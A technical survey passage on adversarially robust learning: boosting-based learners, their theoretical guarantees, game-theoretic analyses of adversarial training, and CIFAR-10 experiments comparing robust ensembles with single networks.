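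For a small class, a computer can implement the oracle by trying every classifier. Training a neural network usually achieves a low weighted error, but isn't guaranteed to achieve the lowest. Listing the perturbations is the bigger obstacle, since a small colour photograph can have $17^{3072}$ of them.

### Why a single member of the class can fail

Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, removed the dependence on the number of perturbations. They proved that every class with finite VC dimension is robustly learnable, even if the perturbation sets are infinite. For some classes, however, the learner has to output a classifier outside the class, which is what "improperly" means in the title.

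A small version of their counterexample has three inputs, all labeled $+$, whose perturbation sets don't overlap. There are three classifiers, each of which labels everything $+$ except for a single perturbation, its hole. The three holes lie in different perturbation sets. Suppose only two of the three inputs ever occur, equally often. Then the only perfectly robust classifier is the one with its hole near the input that never occurs. A learner that has seen one example can rule out the classifier with its hole near that input, but it has to guess which of the other two inputs occurs. If it guesses wrong, its robust error is 1/2, so its expected robust error is 1/4.

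A few more examples would settle the question in this small case, so the full construction uses $3m$ inputs, of which $2m$ occur, and one classifier for every way of placing holes near $m$ of the inputs. After $m$ training examples, at least half of the inputs that occur are still unseen, and any classifier from the class must have holes near $m$ of the $3m$ inputs. For some choice of the $2m$ inputs, the learned classifier's expected robust error is at least 1/4. Montasser and colleagues combine these constructions for all values of $m$ into one class for which no number of examples is enough.

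Without an adversary, the class for a given $m$ is trivial to learn, because every classifier in it is right on all the original inputs. The class has VC dimension 1 because no pair of inputs gets all four combinations of labels. No two classifiers share a hole, so two holes of the same classifier always get the same label, and holes of different classifiers never both get the label $-$.

A majority vote of any three classifiers solves the problem. No two classifiers share a hole, so at least two of the three answer $+$ at each input, and the majority answers $+$ everywhere. With three inputs, this is the same mistake matrix as before, in which each of three classifiers is wrong once. The vote is not a member of the class, because every member has a hole.

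Adversarial training searches a class, such as the networks of a given architecture, for the member with the lowest robust training error. On the class above, this approach can fail no matter how much data is available. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the same happens with any class of neural networks used in practice.

### Boosting on an enlarged training set

The proof that every class with finite VC dimension $d$ is robustly learnable assumes at first that some member of the class has zero robust error. Its oracle has to do more than the one in Feige and colleagues' method: for any small set of training examples, it returns a member of the class that is right on all of their perturbations. The learner then proceeds as follows:

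1. Call the oracle on every subset of $s$ training examples, where $s$ is proportional to $d$, and collect the classifiers in a list.
2. Enlarge the training set by adding every perturbation of every example. Sort the perturbations into groups on which each listed classifier is either always right or always wrong, and keep one from each group.
3. Run boosting on the enlarged set, with classifiers from the list, until at least 5/9 of the votes are right on every perturbation.
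4. Draw a small random sample of the voters whose majority is still right on every perturbation, and output this smaller vote.

A finite list of classifiers can produce only finitely many patterns of right and wrong answers, so sorting the perturbations by pattern makes the enlarged set finite.

Boosting needs a good classifier for every weighting of the enlarged set, and the list always contains one. Suppose we draw $s$ perturbations according to the weights. By standard learning theory, there is a positive probability that every classifier in the class that is correct on all $s$ of them has a weighted error below 1/3, so at least one draw has this property. The list contains a classifier that is correct on every perturbation of the training examples that the drawn perturbations came from. It is therefore correct on the draw itself, so its weighted error is below 1/3 and its edge is at least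 1/6.

The number of voters needed in the last step depends on the dual VC dimension $d^*$, the size of the largest set of classifiers for which every combination of answers occurs at some input. A random sample of order $d^*$ voters changes the share of right votes by less than 1/18 at every input, so a share of 5/9 stays above 1/2. The dual VC dimension is always below $2^{d+1}$, and for linear classifiers it is of the same order as $d$.

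The smaller vote matters because anyone could rebuild it from a few training examples. Each voter comes from $s$ examples, so the whole vote depends on only $q$ examples, where $q$ is of order $d\,d^*$. The remaining $m-q$ examples then work like a test set. For a fixed choice of the $q$ examples, a vote with robust error above $\varepsilon$ has a probability of at most $(1-\varepsilon)^{m-q}$ of being robustly right on all the others. There are at most $m^q$ choices, so with probability at least $1-\delta$ the robust error on new data is at most

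$$\frac{q\ln m+\ln(1/\delta)}{m-q}.$$

With $q=100$ and $\delta=0.01$, this is 9.3% for 10,000 training examples and 1.2% for 100,000.

This bound doesn't depend on the number of perturbations, but it includes the factor $d^*$, which can make the number of examples exponential in the VC dimension. If each input has at most $k$ perturbations, the same method gives a bound that avoids $d^*$ and grows roughly with $\ln k$, compared with $k\ln k$ for Attias and colleagues. If no member of the class is perfectly robust, the learner first finds the largest part of the training set on which some member is, and runs boosting on that part. It then does nearly as well as the best member of the class, but the number of examples grows with $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

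Finite VC dimension is sufficient for robust learning but not necessary. Suppose there are infinitely many inputs, the adversary may replace any input with any other, and the class contains every possible function. The class then has infinite VC dimension, but only a constant function can be robust, and one example shows which constant to use. Montasser (2023), in *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning*, gives a different complexity measure that characterizes which classes are robustly learnable. He also shows that learners using only the perturbation sets of their training examples, as these boosting methods do, can be far from optimal.

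Adversarial training attempts what the oracle has to do, but it can't guarantee that a network classifies every perturbation correctly. Even with a perfect oracle, the method would be impractical because it needs on the order of $m^d$ calls, or $10^{30}$ for 1,000 examples and a VC dimension of 10. Montasser and colleagues concede that their rule may not be practical, and take it as a reason to try ensembles rather than single classifiers.

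### Calls to an ordinary learner

A year later, the same three researchers showed in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2020) that an oracle with no robustness is enough. The oracle can be any algorithm that learns the class to low ordinary error on every distribution, as in Valiant's model.

If some member of the class is robust on the training examples, it labels all of their perturbations correctly and so has zero error on the enlarged training set. The ordinary learner can therefore reach an error of at most 1/3 on every weighting of that set, which meets the committed-adversary condition with an edge of 1/6 without any robust training. On $N$ perturbed inputs, $\lceil 112\ln N\rceil$ rounds of boosting give a vote in which at least 5/9 of the classifiers are correct on each input.

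This makes the vote robust on the training set. To be robust on new inputs too, the final vote again has to depend on a limited number of original examples, and Montasser and colleagues achieve this with a second layer of boosting around the first. The outer booster puts weights on the perturbations, draws a sample of them, replaces each sampled perturbation with its original example and passes the originals to the inner booster. The inner booster returns a vote that is right on all perturbations of those originals, as the more demanding oracle of 2019 had to. The final classifier is a vote over these votes, and the number of training examples it needs doesn't depend on the number of perturbations.

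The number of calls does. If $|U|$ is the largest number of perturbations of any input, it is of order

$$(\ln m+\ln|U|)^2,$$

with one logarithm for each layer. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10 with $17^{3072}$ perturbations each, both layers take about 976,000 rounds, so the learner would have to be trained nearly a trillion times.

Some dependence on $|U|$ is unavoidable. Montasser and colleagues prove that for some classes and learners, any method of this kind needs at least

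$$\frac{\ln|U|}{\ln(2/\varepsilon)}$$

calls unless it has an enormous number of training examples. For $17^{3072}$ perturbations and $\varepsilon=0.1$, this is about 2,900. The upper and lower bounds thus match only up to a square. The proof uses a learner that gives away as little as its guarantee permits. Its first classifier mislabels a share $\varepsilon/2$ of the perturbations, the next one mislabels a share $\varepsilon/2$ of those, and so on. With a million perturbations per input and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the number of mislabeled ones falls to 50,000, 2,500, 125 and 6 over four calls. As long as any remain, the booster can only guess their labels on examples outside its training set, and its expected robust error is at least 1/4.

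This oracle is the closest to what people already have. Ordinary training often gets an error below 1/3, although the theorem requires this on every weighting, including those concentrated on the most confusing perturbations. A larger problem, which MRBoost shares, is that the booster must either store a weight for every perturbation or sample perturbations according to their weights, and neither is practical for images. Bubeck and colleagues showed in 2019 that, under standard assumptions about computational complexity, some problems are easy to learn in the ordinary sense but intractable to learn robustly, so no shortcut can work for every problem.

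### When an attack returns one perturbation at a time

In adversarial training, the learner has only an attack, not a list of perturbations or a way to sample them. Montasser and colleagues model the attack as a mistake oracle. Given a classifier and an example, the oracle either returns a perturbation that causes a mistake or confirms that none exists. PGD can return such a perturbation, but it can't confirm that none exists.

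Even with a perfect mistake oracle, an ordinary learner may need about $|U|$ attacks. The proof randomly divides a set of perturbations between two inputs with opposite labels. Each attack reveals which input one perturbation belongs to, and the learner's classifiers reveal almost nothing about the rest.

An online learner avoids this problem. It receives examples one at a time, corrects itself after each mistake, and makes at most $M$ mistakes on any sequence that some member of the class labels correctly. The robust learner attacks the current classifier on each training example and passes any harmful perturbation it finds to the online learner. Every successful attack uses up one of the $M$ mistakes, so at most $M$ attacks can succeed, however large the perturbation sets are. The number of training examples, calls and attacks is at most

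$$\frac{2M}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{M}{\delta}.$$

Suppose each input has 100 yes/no features, and the right answer is "yes" if at least one feature in a certain subset is "yes". An online learner can start with all 100 features, answer "yes" if any of them is "yes", and drop the features that were "yes" whenever that answer is wrong. Each mistake removes at least one feature, so the learner makes at most $M=100$ mistakes. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, about 15,200 examples are enough.

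This procedure alternates between attacks and corrections, much like adversarial training, but gradient training of a neural network has no useful mistake bound. A finite VC dimension doesn't guarantee one either. Thresholds on a line have VC dimension 1, yet a sequence of examples can force a mistake every time by repeatedly splitting the interval of thresholds consistent with the earlier examples.

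### Boosting barely robust learners

A learner that already has a little robustness needs far fewer calls. Blum and colleagues write $U^{-1}(U)(x)$ for the larger set from before, the inputs that share a possible perturbation with $x$. Let $c$ be the true rule. A learner is barely robust if, on every distribution where $c$ itself is robust, it returns with high probability a classifier $h$ with

$$\Pr\big[h(\tilde x)=h(x)\text{ for all }\tilde x\in U^{-1}(U)(x)\big]\ge\beta\quad\text{and}\quad\Pr\big[h(x)\ne c(x)\big]\le\varepsilon_0.$$

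The first condition requires only that the answer stay the same, not that it be right. A constant classifier meets it with $\beta=1$, so the second condition is needed to rule out such useless solutions.

Each classifier in the cascade trains only on examples where no earlier classifier is robust. After $T$ rounds, at most a share $(1-\beta)^T$ of the data remains. Ordinary mistakes add at most $\varepsilon_0/\beta$ to the robust error, because the classifier from round $t$ is applied to at most a share $(1-\beta)^{t-1}$ of the data. To bring the robust error below $\varepsilon$, $\ln(2/\varepsilon)/\beta$ calls to a learner with ordinary error $\varepsilon_0=\beta\varepsilon/2$ are enough. With $\beta=\varepsilon=0.1$, this means 30 calls and an ordinary error of at most 0.5%, regardless of the number of perturbations. Later rounds need more data, though, because when only 5% of the examples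 remain, the learner has to draw about twenty to find one it can use.

An ordinary error of 0.5% is a strict requirement, and it gets stricter as the target $\varepsilon$ shrinks. Ordinary boosting on top of the cascade removes this dependence, because the cascade then only has to reach a robust error of 1/3. With $\beta=0.1$, reaching that error takes 18 calls and requires an ordinary error of at most $\beta/6$, or 1.7%.

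Blum and colleagues show that the original perturbation set is not enough by using a problem with infinitely many pairs of inputs. Each pair has one positive and one negative input, and the adversary can move either of them to the point halfway between them. The true rule gives each halfway point one of the two labels, and only the input with that label occurs in the data. A learner can label every original input correctly and toss a coin for each halfway point. This makes it robust on half of the data, but the coin tosses contain no information about the true labels of the halfway points. Training examples reveal these labels only for the pairs they come from, so any algorithm has to guess the others.

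This learner's coin-tossing classifier has zero robustness over the larger set. The positive and negative inputs of a pair share a perturbation, so each is in the other's larger set, but the classifier gives them different labels.

Blum and colleagues turn a robust classifier into a barely robust one by choosing a label, say $+$, and finding all inputs where the classifier predicts $+$ on the whole perturbation set. The new classifier predicts $+$ on everything that shares a perturbation with one of these inputs and $-$ elsewhere, so its prediction is constant over the larger set around each of them. Choosing the more common label covers about half of the data, or about $1/K$ with $K$ labels.

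In a variant of the method that needs few labels, the first classifier trains on labeled examples and then labels the data for all later rounds. The learner must tolerate a few wrong labels, because the first classifier's mistakes end up in the later training data.

For neural networks, Blum and colleagues suggest adversarially training a network at twice the radius, training a second network on only the examples where the first is not robust at that radius, and so on. They leave open whether existing training methods keep making progress on the leftover examples, where every earlier network failed. The limit on ordinary errors is also hard to meet: it is 1.7% for $\beta=0.1$, while Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network misclassified 12.7% of clean images. Finally, running the cascade requires checking that a classifier's answer is constant over a whole region around the input, which takes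 a guaranteed radius and not just a PGD search.

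## Why the guarantees weaken when neural networks play

Boosting and adversarial training both alternate between a move by the adversary and a move by the learner. They differ in which player changes its strategy gradually, and in what they keep at the end:

| | Boosting | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| **Adversary's move** | A gradual change to the weights, by a no-regret method | A new PGD attack on the current network |
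| **Learner's move** | A new classifier that beats chance on the current weights | One gradient step on the perturbed inputs |
| **Output** | A vote of the classifiers from all rounds | The last network |

### Either player can be the gradual one

In a finite game, the players' average strategies become nearly optimal whether the learner updates gradually and the adversary best-responds, as in adversarial training, or the two swap roles, as in boosting. Freund and Schapire use the first schedule to prove the minimax theorem.

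Gradient steps can replace multiplicative weights if the learner's loss is convex in its parameters. *No-Regret Dynamics in the Fenchel Game* (Wang, Abernethy and Levy, 2021) shows that gradient descent on a convex function $f$ is a game of this kind. The learner picks a point $x$, the opponent picks a slope $y$, and the learner's loss is $xy-f^*(y)$, where $f^*(y)$ is the largest value of $xy-f(x)$ over all $x$. The opponent's best response to $x$ is the slope of $f$ at $x$, so the learner's step is an ordinary gradient step on $f$. For $f(x)=x^2/2$, the loss is $xy-y^2/2$, the best response is $y=x$, and a step of size $\eta$ takes the learner from $x$ to $(1-\eta)x$. This procedure is adversarial training with a convex loss and an exact attack, and if the parameters are averaged over $T$ rounds, the value of $f$ at the average is within order $1/\sqrt T$ of the minimum.

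The guarantee fails if neither player updates gradually. In *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games*, Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues (2022) study a learner that trains to the optimum against each attack before the next one begins. Their classifiers are linear, so the worst perturbation moves each feature by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight.

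An example with a single feature shows the problem. Suppose the feature equals 0.01 for positive examples and −0.01 for negative ones, and $\varepsilon=0.02$. Let $m$ be its value for positive examples after the attack, and let the learner's loss be $1-wm+w^2/2$, so that the best response is the weight $w=m$. Training on clean data gives $w=0.01$. The adversary then moves the positive examples to −0.01, and the learner responds with $w=-0.01$. Next, the adversary moves them to 0.03, and the learner responds with $w=0.03$. From then on, the weight alternates between −0.01 and 0.03. Its average is 0.01, but the optimal weight is zero. If the learner moves only a tenth of the way to its best response in each round, the weight ends up between −0.001 and 0.003.

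Balcan and colleagues prove that their game has an equilibrium in which the adversary shifts the weak features until their averages are zero and the learner ignores them. If there are enough weak features, the players won't reach this equilibrium by alternating best responses. On artificial data with one reliable feature and about 2,000 weak ones, the alternating method had 100% accuracy on clean examples and 0% on attacked ones. Substituting the formula for the worst perturbation into the loss and minimizing that directly gave 70% accuracy on both.

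Balcan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to tell handwritten zeros from ones. When the classifier took one gradient step per attack, the alternating method was about as robust as direct minimization. With two steps it lost 10 percentage points, and with three almost 20. A short calculation explains the good result with one step, which they call surprising. The worst-case loss contains the term $\varepsilon|w|$, which has the same slope as $\varepsilon\,\text{sign}(w)\,w$ with the sign held fixed. A single step against a new attack is therefore a gradient step on the worst-case loss. Adversarial training of neural networks normally takes one step per attack, so the loss of robustness from taking several steps is not the main threat to it.

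### Convexity and the oracle that replaces it

A bigger problem is that a neural network's loss isn't convex in its weights. Take a network with two hidden units that computes

$$\max(0,ax)+\max(0,bx).$$

The network $\max(0, ax) + \max(0, bx)$ outputs $|x|$ both when $a=1$ and $b=-1$ and when $a=-1$ and $b=1$. Averaging the weights of these two networks gives $a=b=0$, and the output is then zero for every input. If $|x|$ is the correct output, both networks are perfect but the averaged network is useless. This also shows that the loss is not convex in the weights, so the regret bound for gradient steps, which relies on convexity, fails.

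If the learner picks a network at random from several, its expected loss is still linear in the probabilities of picking each one. The game over such mixtures therefore keeps its good properties, but the learner has to find a good response among all possible networks, which is a nonconvex problem. Boosting leaves this problem to the weak learner, which it treats as an oracle.

Chen, Lucier and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Optimization for Non-Convex Objectives*, give the clearest version of this approach. They consider $m$ loss functions $L_1,\dots,L_m$ with values between 0 and 1, such as a network's average loss under $m$ kinds of image corruption. An $\alpha$-approximate oracle takes any weighting of these functions and returns a model whose weighted loss is at most $\alpha$ times the lowest possible. The adversary puts exponentially more weight on the functions where past models did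 badly, and the oracle answers each weighting with a model $x_t$. After $T$ rounds, a uniform draw from the models satisfies

$$\max_i\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^T L_i(x_t)\;\le\;\alpha\tau+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln m}{T}},$$

where $\tau$ is the lowest worst-case loss of any single model. For four corruptions, the last term falls to 0.05 after 1,110 rounds.

The proof does not use convexity. The adversary has low regret, so the left side exceeds the average loss in the game by at most the square-root term. The oracle keeps the loss in each round to at most $\alpha$ times the lowest possible for that weighting. This lowest loss is at most $\tau$, because some model has a loss of at most $\tau$ on every function and therefore on every weighting.

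The same argument works with the value $v$ of the game in place of $\tau$, which can make the bound much lower. With three classifiers that each err on a different one of three examples, $\tau$ is 1, because every classifier is wrong somewhere, but $v$ is 1/3. An oracle with $\alpha<1.5$ is then a weak learner, and after enough rounds the expected error on each example stays below 1/2, so the majority vote classifies all three correctly.

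If the loss is convex in the model's predictions, as the usual cross-entropy loss is, averaging the models' predictions does at least as well as drawing a model at random. For neural networks, this average is itself a network with one more layer. But Chen and colleagues prove that finding a single good model in the original set is NP-hard in general, even with an exact oracle.

The method was tested on handwritten digits with four sets of four corruptions, using a network with 1,024 hidden units. It had a lower worst-case loss than training on each corruption separately, alternating between corruptions, or weighting them equally. Averaging the predictions of 50 networks lowered the worst-case loss further, to between 0.19 and 0.34 across the four sets, compared with between 1.25 and 1.31 for one of the networks drawn at random.

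Chen and colleagues assume, without proof, that gradient training of a network is an $\alpha$-approximate oracle. In ordinary boosting, such an assumption is easy to check by computing the network's weighted error on the training examples. AdaBoost's bound uses these measured errors, so it holds for neural networks too. But because training is nonconvex, there is no guarantee that the next round will produce another network with an edge.

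If the adversary perturbs inputs, the list of loss functions would need an entry for every possible perturbation. Chen and colleagues extend their theorem to infinitely many loss functions, but only if the loss is concave in the adversary's choice. A network's loss isn't concave in the perturbation, which also makes the worst perturbation hard to find.

### When the attack misses

An attack that falls short of the best response weakens the guarantee. If the attack in round $t$ causes a loss that is $e_t$ lower than the worst possible, the bound on the learner's average strategy rises by the average of the $e_t$. Nobody knows these numbers for a large network, since computing them would require finding the worst perturbation.

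A weak attack can greatly overstate a network's robustness. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (Robey, Latorre and colleagues, 2023) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10 against Goodfellow and colleagues' one-step attack. At the end of training, the network classified 94.2% of test images correctly under that attack, compared with 75.4% of clean images. Its accuracy fell to 1.5% under ten steps of PGD and to zero under an improved version of PGD. A booster that measured robustness with the one-step attack would assign this network an edge of 0.44, although the network is not robust.

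Training against PGD gives a smaller discrepancy. The best checkpoint saved during this training had an accuracy of 46.7% under ten steps of PGD, 45.9% under forty steps, and 43.6% under a ten-step attack that Robey and colleagues designed. An edge of 0.03 measured with PGD could therefore be an artifact of the attack.

Under the committed-adversary condition, the perturbations are fixed before the learner moves, so the learner's error on them is easy to measure and the edge is real. But the adversary then needs a no-regret distribution over all perturbations, which PGD doesn't provide.

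### Two players with different losses

PGD falls short partly because it maximizes the cross-entropy rather than the error. An attack is meant to cause a wrong answer, but the error is always 0 or 1, so its gradient can't guide the search. The cross-entropy is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the right label.

Robey and colleagues show that this can lead the attack away from a mistake. Take ten labels and two possible perturbations:

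- Perturbation A gives the right label a probability of 0.11, one wrong label 0.09 and the other eight 0.10 each. The network is still right, and the cross-entropy is 2.21.
- Perturbation B gives the right label 0.49 and one wrong label 0.51. The network is wrong, and the cross-entropy is 0.71.

An attack that maximizes cross-entropy chooses A and misses the mistake at B, even if it finds the exact maximum.

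They conclude that using a surrogate loss for both players removes all guarantees on robustness, and *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on the same work, repeats the claim that this is a fundamental flaw. This goes too far, because the surrogate loss still bounds the robust error. A wrong answer always has a cross-entropy of at least $\ln 2\approx0.69$, since the right label then has a probability of at most 1/2. The robust error is therefore at most the average worst-case cross-entropy divided by 0.69. If that average is 0.1, at most 14.4% of the examples are vulnerable. The bound requires an attack that finds the exact worst case, and it is useless once the average exceeds 0.69.

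The number of labels also limits the problem. With $K$ labels, a correct prediction has a cross-entropy of at most $\ln K$, which is 2.30 for ten labels, so a perturbation that raises the loss above that always causes a mistake. With two labels, this bound is $\ln 2$, which is also the lowest cross-entropy a wrong prediction can have, so an attack that exactly maximizes the cross-entropy finds a mistake whenever there is one.

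Robey and colleagues' remedy is to give the players different objectives. For each wrong label $j$, the attacker maximizes

$$f_j(x')-f_y(x'),$$

the network's score for $j$ minus its score for the right label $y$. It then keeps the perturbation with the largest difference, and a positive difference means a mistake. The learner still minimizes cross-entropy, but at this perturbation. The game is no longer zero-sum, since the attacker doesn't maximize the loss that the learner minimizes. With exact searches, this attack finds a mistake whenever one exists, and the learner's cross-entropy still bounds the robust error from above. In the example, it chooses B.

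They call the attack BETA and also use it for training. The table shows results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The columns for accuracy under attack give the lowest result across the five attacks they tried. TRADES and MART are two common variants of adversarial training.

| Training method | Clean images, best checkpoint | Under attack, best checkpoint | Under attack, last checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
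| **PGD, 10 steps** | 83.71% | 43.64% | 39.45% |
| **TRADES, 10 steps** | 81.64% | 43.34% | 40.97% |
| **MART, 10 steps** | 78.80% | 44.81% | 41.12% |
| **BETA, 10 steps** | 85.37% | 44.32% | 44.12% |
| **BETA, 20 steps** | 82.11% | 45.27% | 45.25% |

At the best checkpoint, BETA is about as robust as the other methods. Its clear advantage is that its robustness doesn't decline late in training. Robey and colleagues attribute the other methods' decline to the wrong attack objective. But the objective is equally wrong for training and test images and at every stage of training, so it can't by itself explain the decline. BETA runs a separate search for each of the nine wrong labels, which takes about nine times as much computation per step as PGD.

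When used to test robustness, BETA with 30 steps came within 0.17 percentage points of AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks, on nine of the most robust published networks. An existing attack that also searches for each wrong label separately did as well or slightly better on all nine, so the improvement over PGD seems to come from aiming at specific wrong labels. The search is still nonconcave, so BETA can also miss mistakes.

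Boosting can use different losses without this problem. A weak learner may train on cross-entropy or any other loss, because the adversary reweights examples based on actual mistakes and the theorem depends only on the measured error.

### The general problem is hard

Better algorithms for min-max problems might remove these obstacles, but there is now a proof that no efficient algorithm exists for the general case. Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2026), in *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries*, consider

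$$\min_{x\in[0,1]^d}\;\max_{y\in[0,1]^d}\;f(x,y),$$

where $f$ has values between −1 and 1, and both $f$ and its gradient are 1-Lipschitz. The algorithm can ask for the value and gradient of $f$ at any point, but knows nothing else about it. Its task is only to find an $\varepsilon$-approximate stationary point, where the gradients promise neither player an improvement of more than $\varepsilon$ from moving anywhere in its own cube:

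$$-\nabla_xf(x,y)^\top(x'-x)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad\nabla_yf(x,y)^\top(y'-y)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{for all }x',y'.$$

If $\varepsilon$ shrinks like one over a suitable polynomial in $d$, every algorithm needs at least $2^{d^c}$ queries on some function, for a constant $c>0$. This holds even if the algorithm has unlimited computation between queries and access to derivatives up to any fixed order. Earlier results either let one player's choice restrict the other's or relied on an unproven assumption about computational complexity.

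Minimizing $f$ without an opponent takes on the order of $1/\varepsilon^2$ queries, even if $f$ isn't convex. If $f$ is concave in $y$ but not convex in $x$, finding a suitable local solution takes a number of queries polynomial in $d$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The number becomes exponential when both players face a nonconvex problem, as they do in adversarial training.

The theorem means that smoothness alone can't guarantee efficient convergence to high precision, so any such guarantee for adversarial training has to use special properties of networks or data. It doesn't show that adversarial training of real networks is hard, because it concerns worst-case functions, and the ones in the proof encode a logic circuit rather than a network's loss on images. The constant $c$ is also tiny. The proof turns a problem of size $m$, which takes about $2^{m^{1/3}}$ queries, into a game whose dimension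 $d$ is of order $m^{12}$, so the bound is about $2^{d^{1/36}}$. For a billion dimensions, ignoring constants, this is fewer than four queries. Bernasconi and colleagues also leave open whether a polynomial number of queries is enough for any fixed $\varepsilon$.

### Networks with a convex game inside

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) use one such property in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*. Each player in their games is a network, and the payoff is convex in one network's output and concave in the other's. The problem is nonconvex only because the players adjust weights instead of choosing outputs directly.

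The players take turns making gradient steps, which matters even in the game with payoff $xy$, whose equilibrium is at zero. If both players move at once with step size 0.1, their distance from the equilibrium grows by a factor of 1.64 in 100 steps. If they alternate, they circle the equilibrium without approaching it, although their average position over a full circuit is close to zero. For the latest strategies to converge, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis require a payoff with a strongly convex term in one player's output, a strongly concave term in the other's, and a coupling term that is linear in each output.

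The weights then provably converge exponentially fast to an equilibrium, with high probability over random starting weights. An equilibrium must exist, and the networks must have one hidden layer, a smooth activation function, and enough width that their weights barely need to move. Near the starting point, small changes in the weights can push the outputs in any direction, so a player whose output is far from optimal always has a steep gradient to follow. The proof shows that the weights stay in this region.

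For $n$ training examples with $d_0$ input values each, the required width is of order $n^3/d_0$, times a factor that depends on the payoff. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so the required width is about 41 billion hidden units, ignoring that factor and constants. Practical networks are deep and far narrower.

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis mention adversarial training as a motivation, and one of their examples is a network that generates perturbations against a classifier. Their theorem doesn't cover this game because it requires the coupling between the two players to be linear in their outputs. The classifier receives the perturbed image as its input, so the perturbation passes through all of the classifier's layers and the coupling is not linear. In addition, PGD chooses each perturbation directly, without a second network.

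A second theorem in the same paper concerns players that choose inputs to two fixed networks with random weights. In an experiment based on this theorem, two such players learned rock, paper, scissors by adjusting five numbers each, and both approached the optimal strategy of playing each throw a third of the time. This setup is closer to an attack on an untrained network than to adversarial training, where the classifier's weights change after every attack.

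## Robust boosting of neural networks and trees in experiments

The boosting theorems for perturbed inputs assume exact attacks and a weak learner that never fails. Neither assumption holds for neural networks, so experiments are needed to determine whether robust boosting works for them. Most of the evidence comes from two methods published in 2021 and 2022. Both sum the scores of several adversarially trained networks instead of taking a majority vote.

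### Five small networks against one large one

Abernethy and colleagues build the sum one network at a time. Let $F_{t-1}$ be the summed scores after $t-1$ rounds and $L$ the cross-entropy. Round $t$ trains a new network $g$ and its weight $\beta$ to minimize

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{x'\in U(x_i)}L\big(F_{t-1}(x')+\beta g(x'),\,y_i\big),$$

with PGD in place of the exact maximum. Running PGD through all the earlier networks takes a lot of time and memory. They therefore replace $F_{t-1}(x')$ by $F_{t-1}(x_i)$, the earlier networks' scores on the unperturbed image, which they compute once and store.

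On CIFAR-10, the five rounds took 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 passes through the training data. The baseline was a single ResNet-110 trained with ordinary adversarial training (the number in a ResNet's name is its layer count). The test attack was 20 steps of PGD from ten random starting points. The table gives the accuracy under attack for four limits on the change to each color value.

| Model | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
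|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One ResNet-110** | 69.0% | 63.4% | 46.0% | 28.9% |
| **Five ResNet-20s** | 69.2% | 62.7% | 45.6% | 27.4% |
| **Five ResNet-32s** | 70.1% | 64.6% | 47.4% | 29.7% |

The five ResNet-32s are about one point better than the ResNet-110 at every limit, but the five ResNet-20s are worse at three of the four. Abernethy and colleagues conclude that the individual networks need a certain complexity to compete. The ensembles' main advantage was speed. They trained in a fraction of the time, and for any given training time they were more robust than the single network. However, five ResNet-32s have slightly more parameters than a ResNet-110. On ImageNet, the ensemble reached 14% against 11% for a ResNet-50 at 8/255, but it was much larger.

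A second experiment, which doesn't depend on PGD, applies the same boosting method to networks whose answers are averaged over random noise in the input. Averaging guarantees that no change to the input within a certain radius can alter the answer. On CIFAR-10, five boosted ResNet-32s were right with a guaranteed Euclidean radius of 0.75 on 50.1% of images, compared with 48% for an earlier single network. At a radius of 0.5, they were slightly behind, with 57.4% against 58%.

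### MRBoost against larger networks

The version of MRBoost that Zhang and colleagues ran on neural networks draws training images uniformly. For each image, PGD attacks the summed scores of all networks so far, including the new one, which then takes a gradient step on its own loss at the perturbed image. The loss is a variant of cross-entropy (CE) that also depends on a wrong label $y'$:

$$\text{CE}(g(x'),y)+\text{CE}(-g(x'),y').$$

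The first term falls as the correct label's score rises, and the second falls as the score of $y'$ drops. Minimizing their sum widens the gap between the two scores. With only two labels, the sum is twice the ordinary cross-entropy.

They trained five ResNet-18s in this way on CIFAR-10 and tested them with 20 steps of PGD at 8/255. They compared the result with their own implementation of Abernethy and colleagues' method and with two larger models, each trained as a whole.

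| Model | Clean images | Under attack, first network | Under attack, full model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Five ResNet-18s trained as one network** | 82.61% | – | 51.73% |
| **One ResNet-152** | 82.67% | – | 52.32% |
| **Earlier boosting method, five ResNet-18s** | 82.78% | 50.97% | 53.28% |
| **MRBoost, five ResNet-18s** | 86.16% | 51.92% | 54.42% |

MRBoost beats the ResNet-152, which has slightly more parameters, by 2.1 points under attack and 3.5 points on clean images. It also beats the earlier boosting method by 1.1 points, but it already led by 0.95 points after the first round, when each method had trained only one network. Most of the difference between the two boosting methods in this table therefore does not come from boosting.

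The new loss explains the head start, because it also helps in ordinary adversarial training. It raised a single ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD from 50.95% to 51.86% on CIFAR-10 and from 27.09% to 28.25% on CIFAR-100, and it added less than 5% to the training time. Doubling the ordinary cross-entropy instead gave 50.87% on CIFAR-10, so the gain doesn't come from a larger loss. The new loss also raised the accuracy of a bigger network, WideResNet-34-10, under AutoAttack from 50.13% to 52.07%, and it improved four other training methods by 0.2 to 2.0 points.

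### How much of the gain is boosting?

Both methods gain another 2.3 to 2.5 points after the first round. Averaging several networks usually helps even without boosting, so the natural comparison is with five separately trained ResNet-18s, which Zhang and colleagues' tables don't include. The closest comparison is Dbouk and Shanbhag's test of random draws from four networks, where MRBoost's networks were only 0.4 points more accurate under attack than separately trained ones.

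A small effect would not be surprising, since both practical algorithms leave out much of the game. Most importantly, they omit the adversary's weights on the examples. The theorems guarantee a vote that is correct on every training example because the adversary can put more weight on the examples that the learners keep misclassifying. If images are drawn uniformly, an image that all five networks misclassify is no more likely to be drawn in the last round than in the first, so the guarantee no longer holds.

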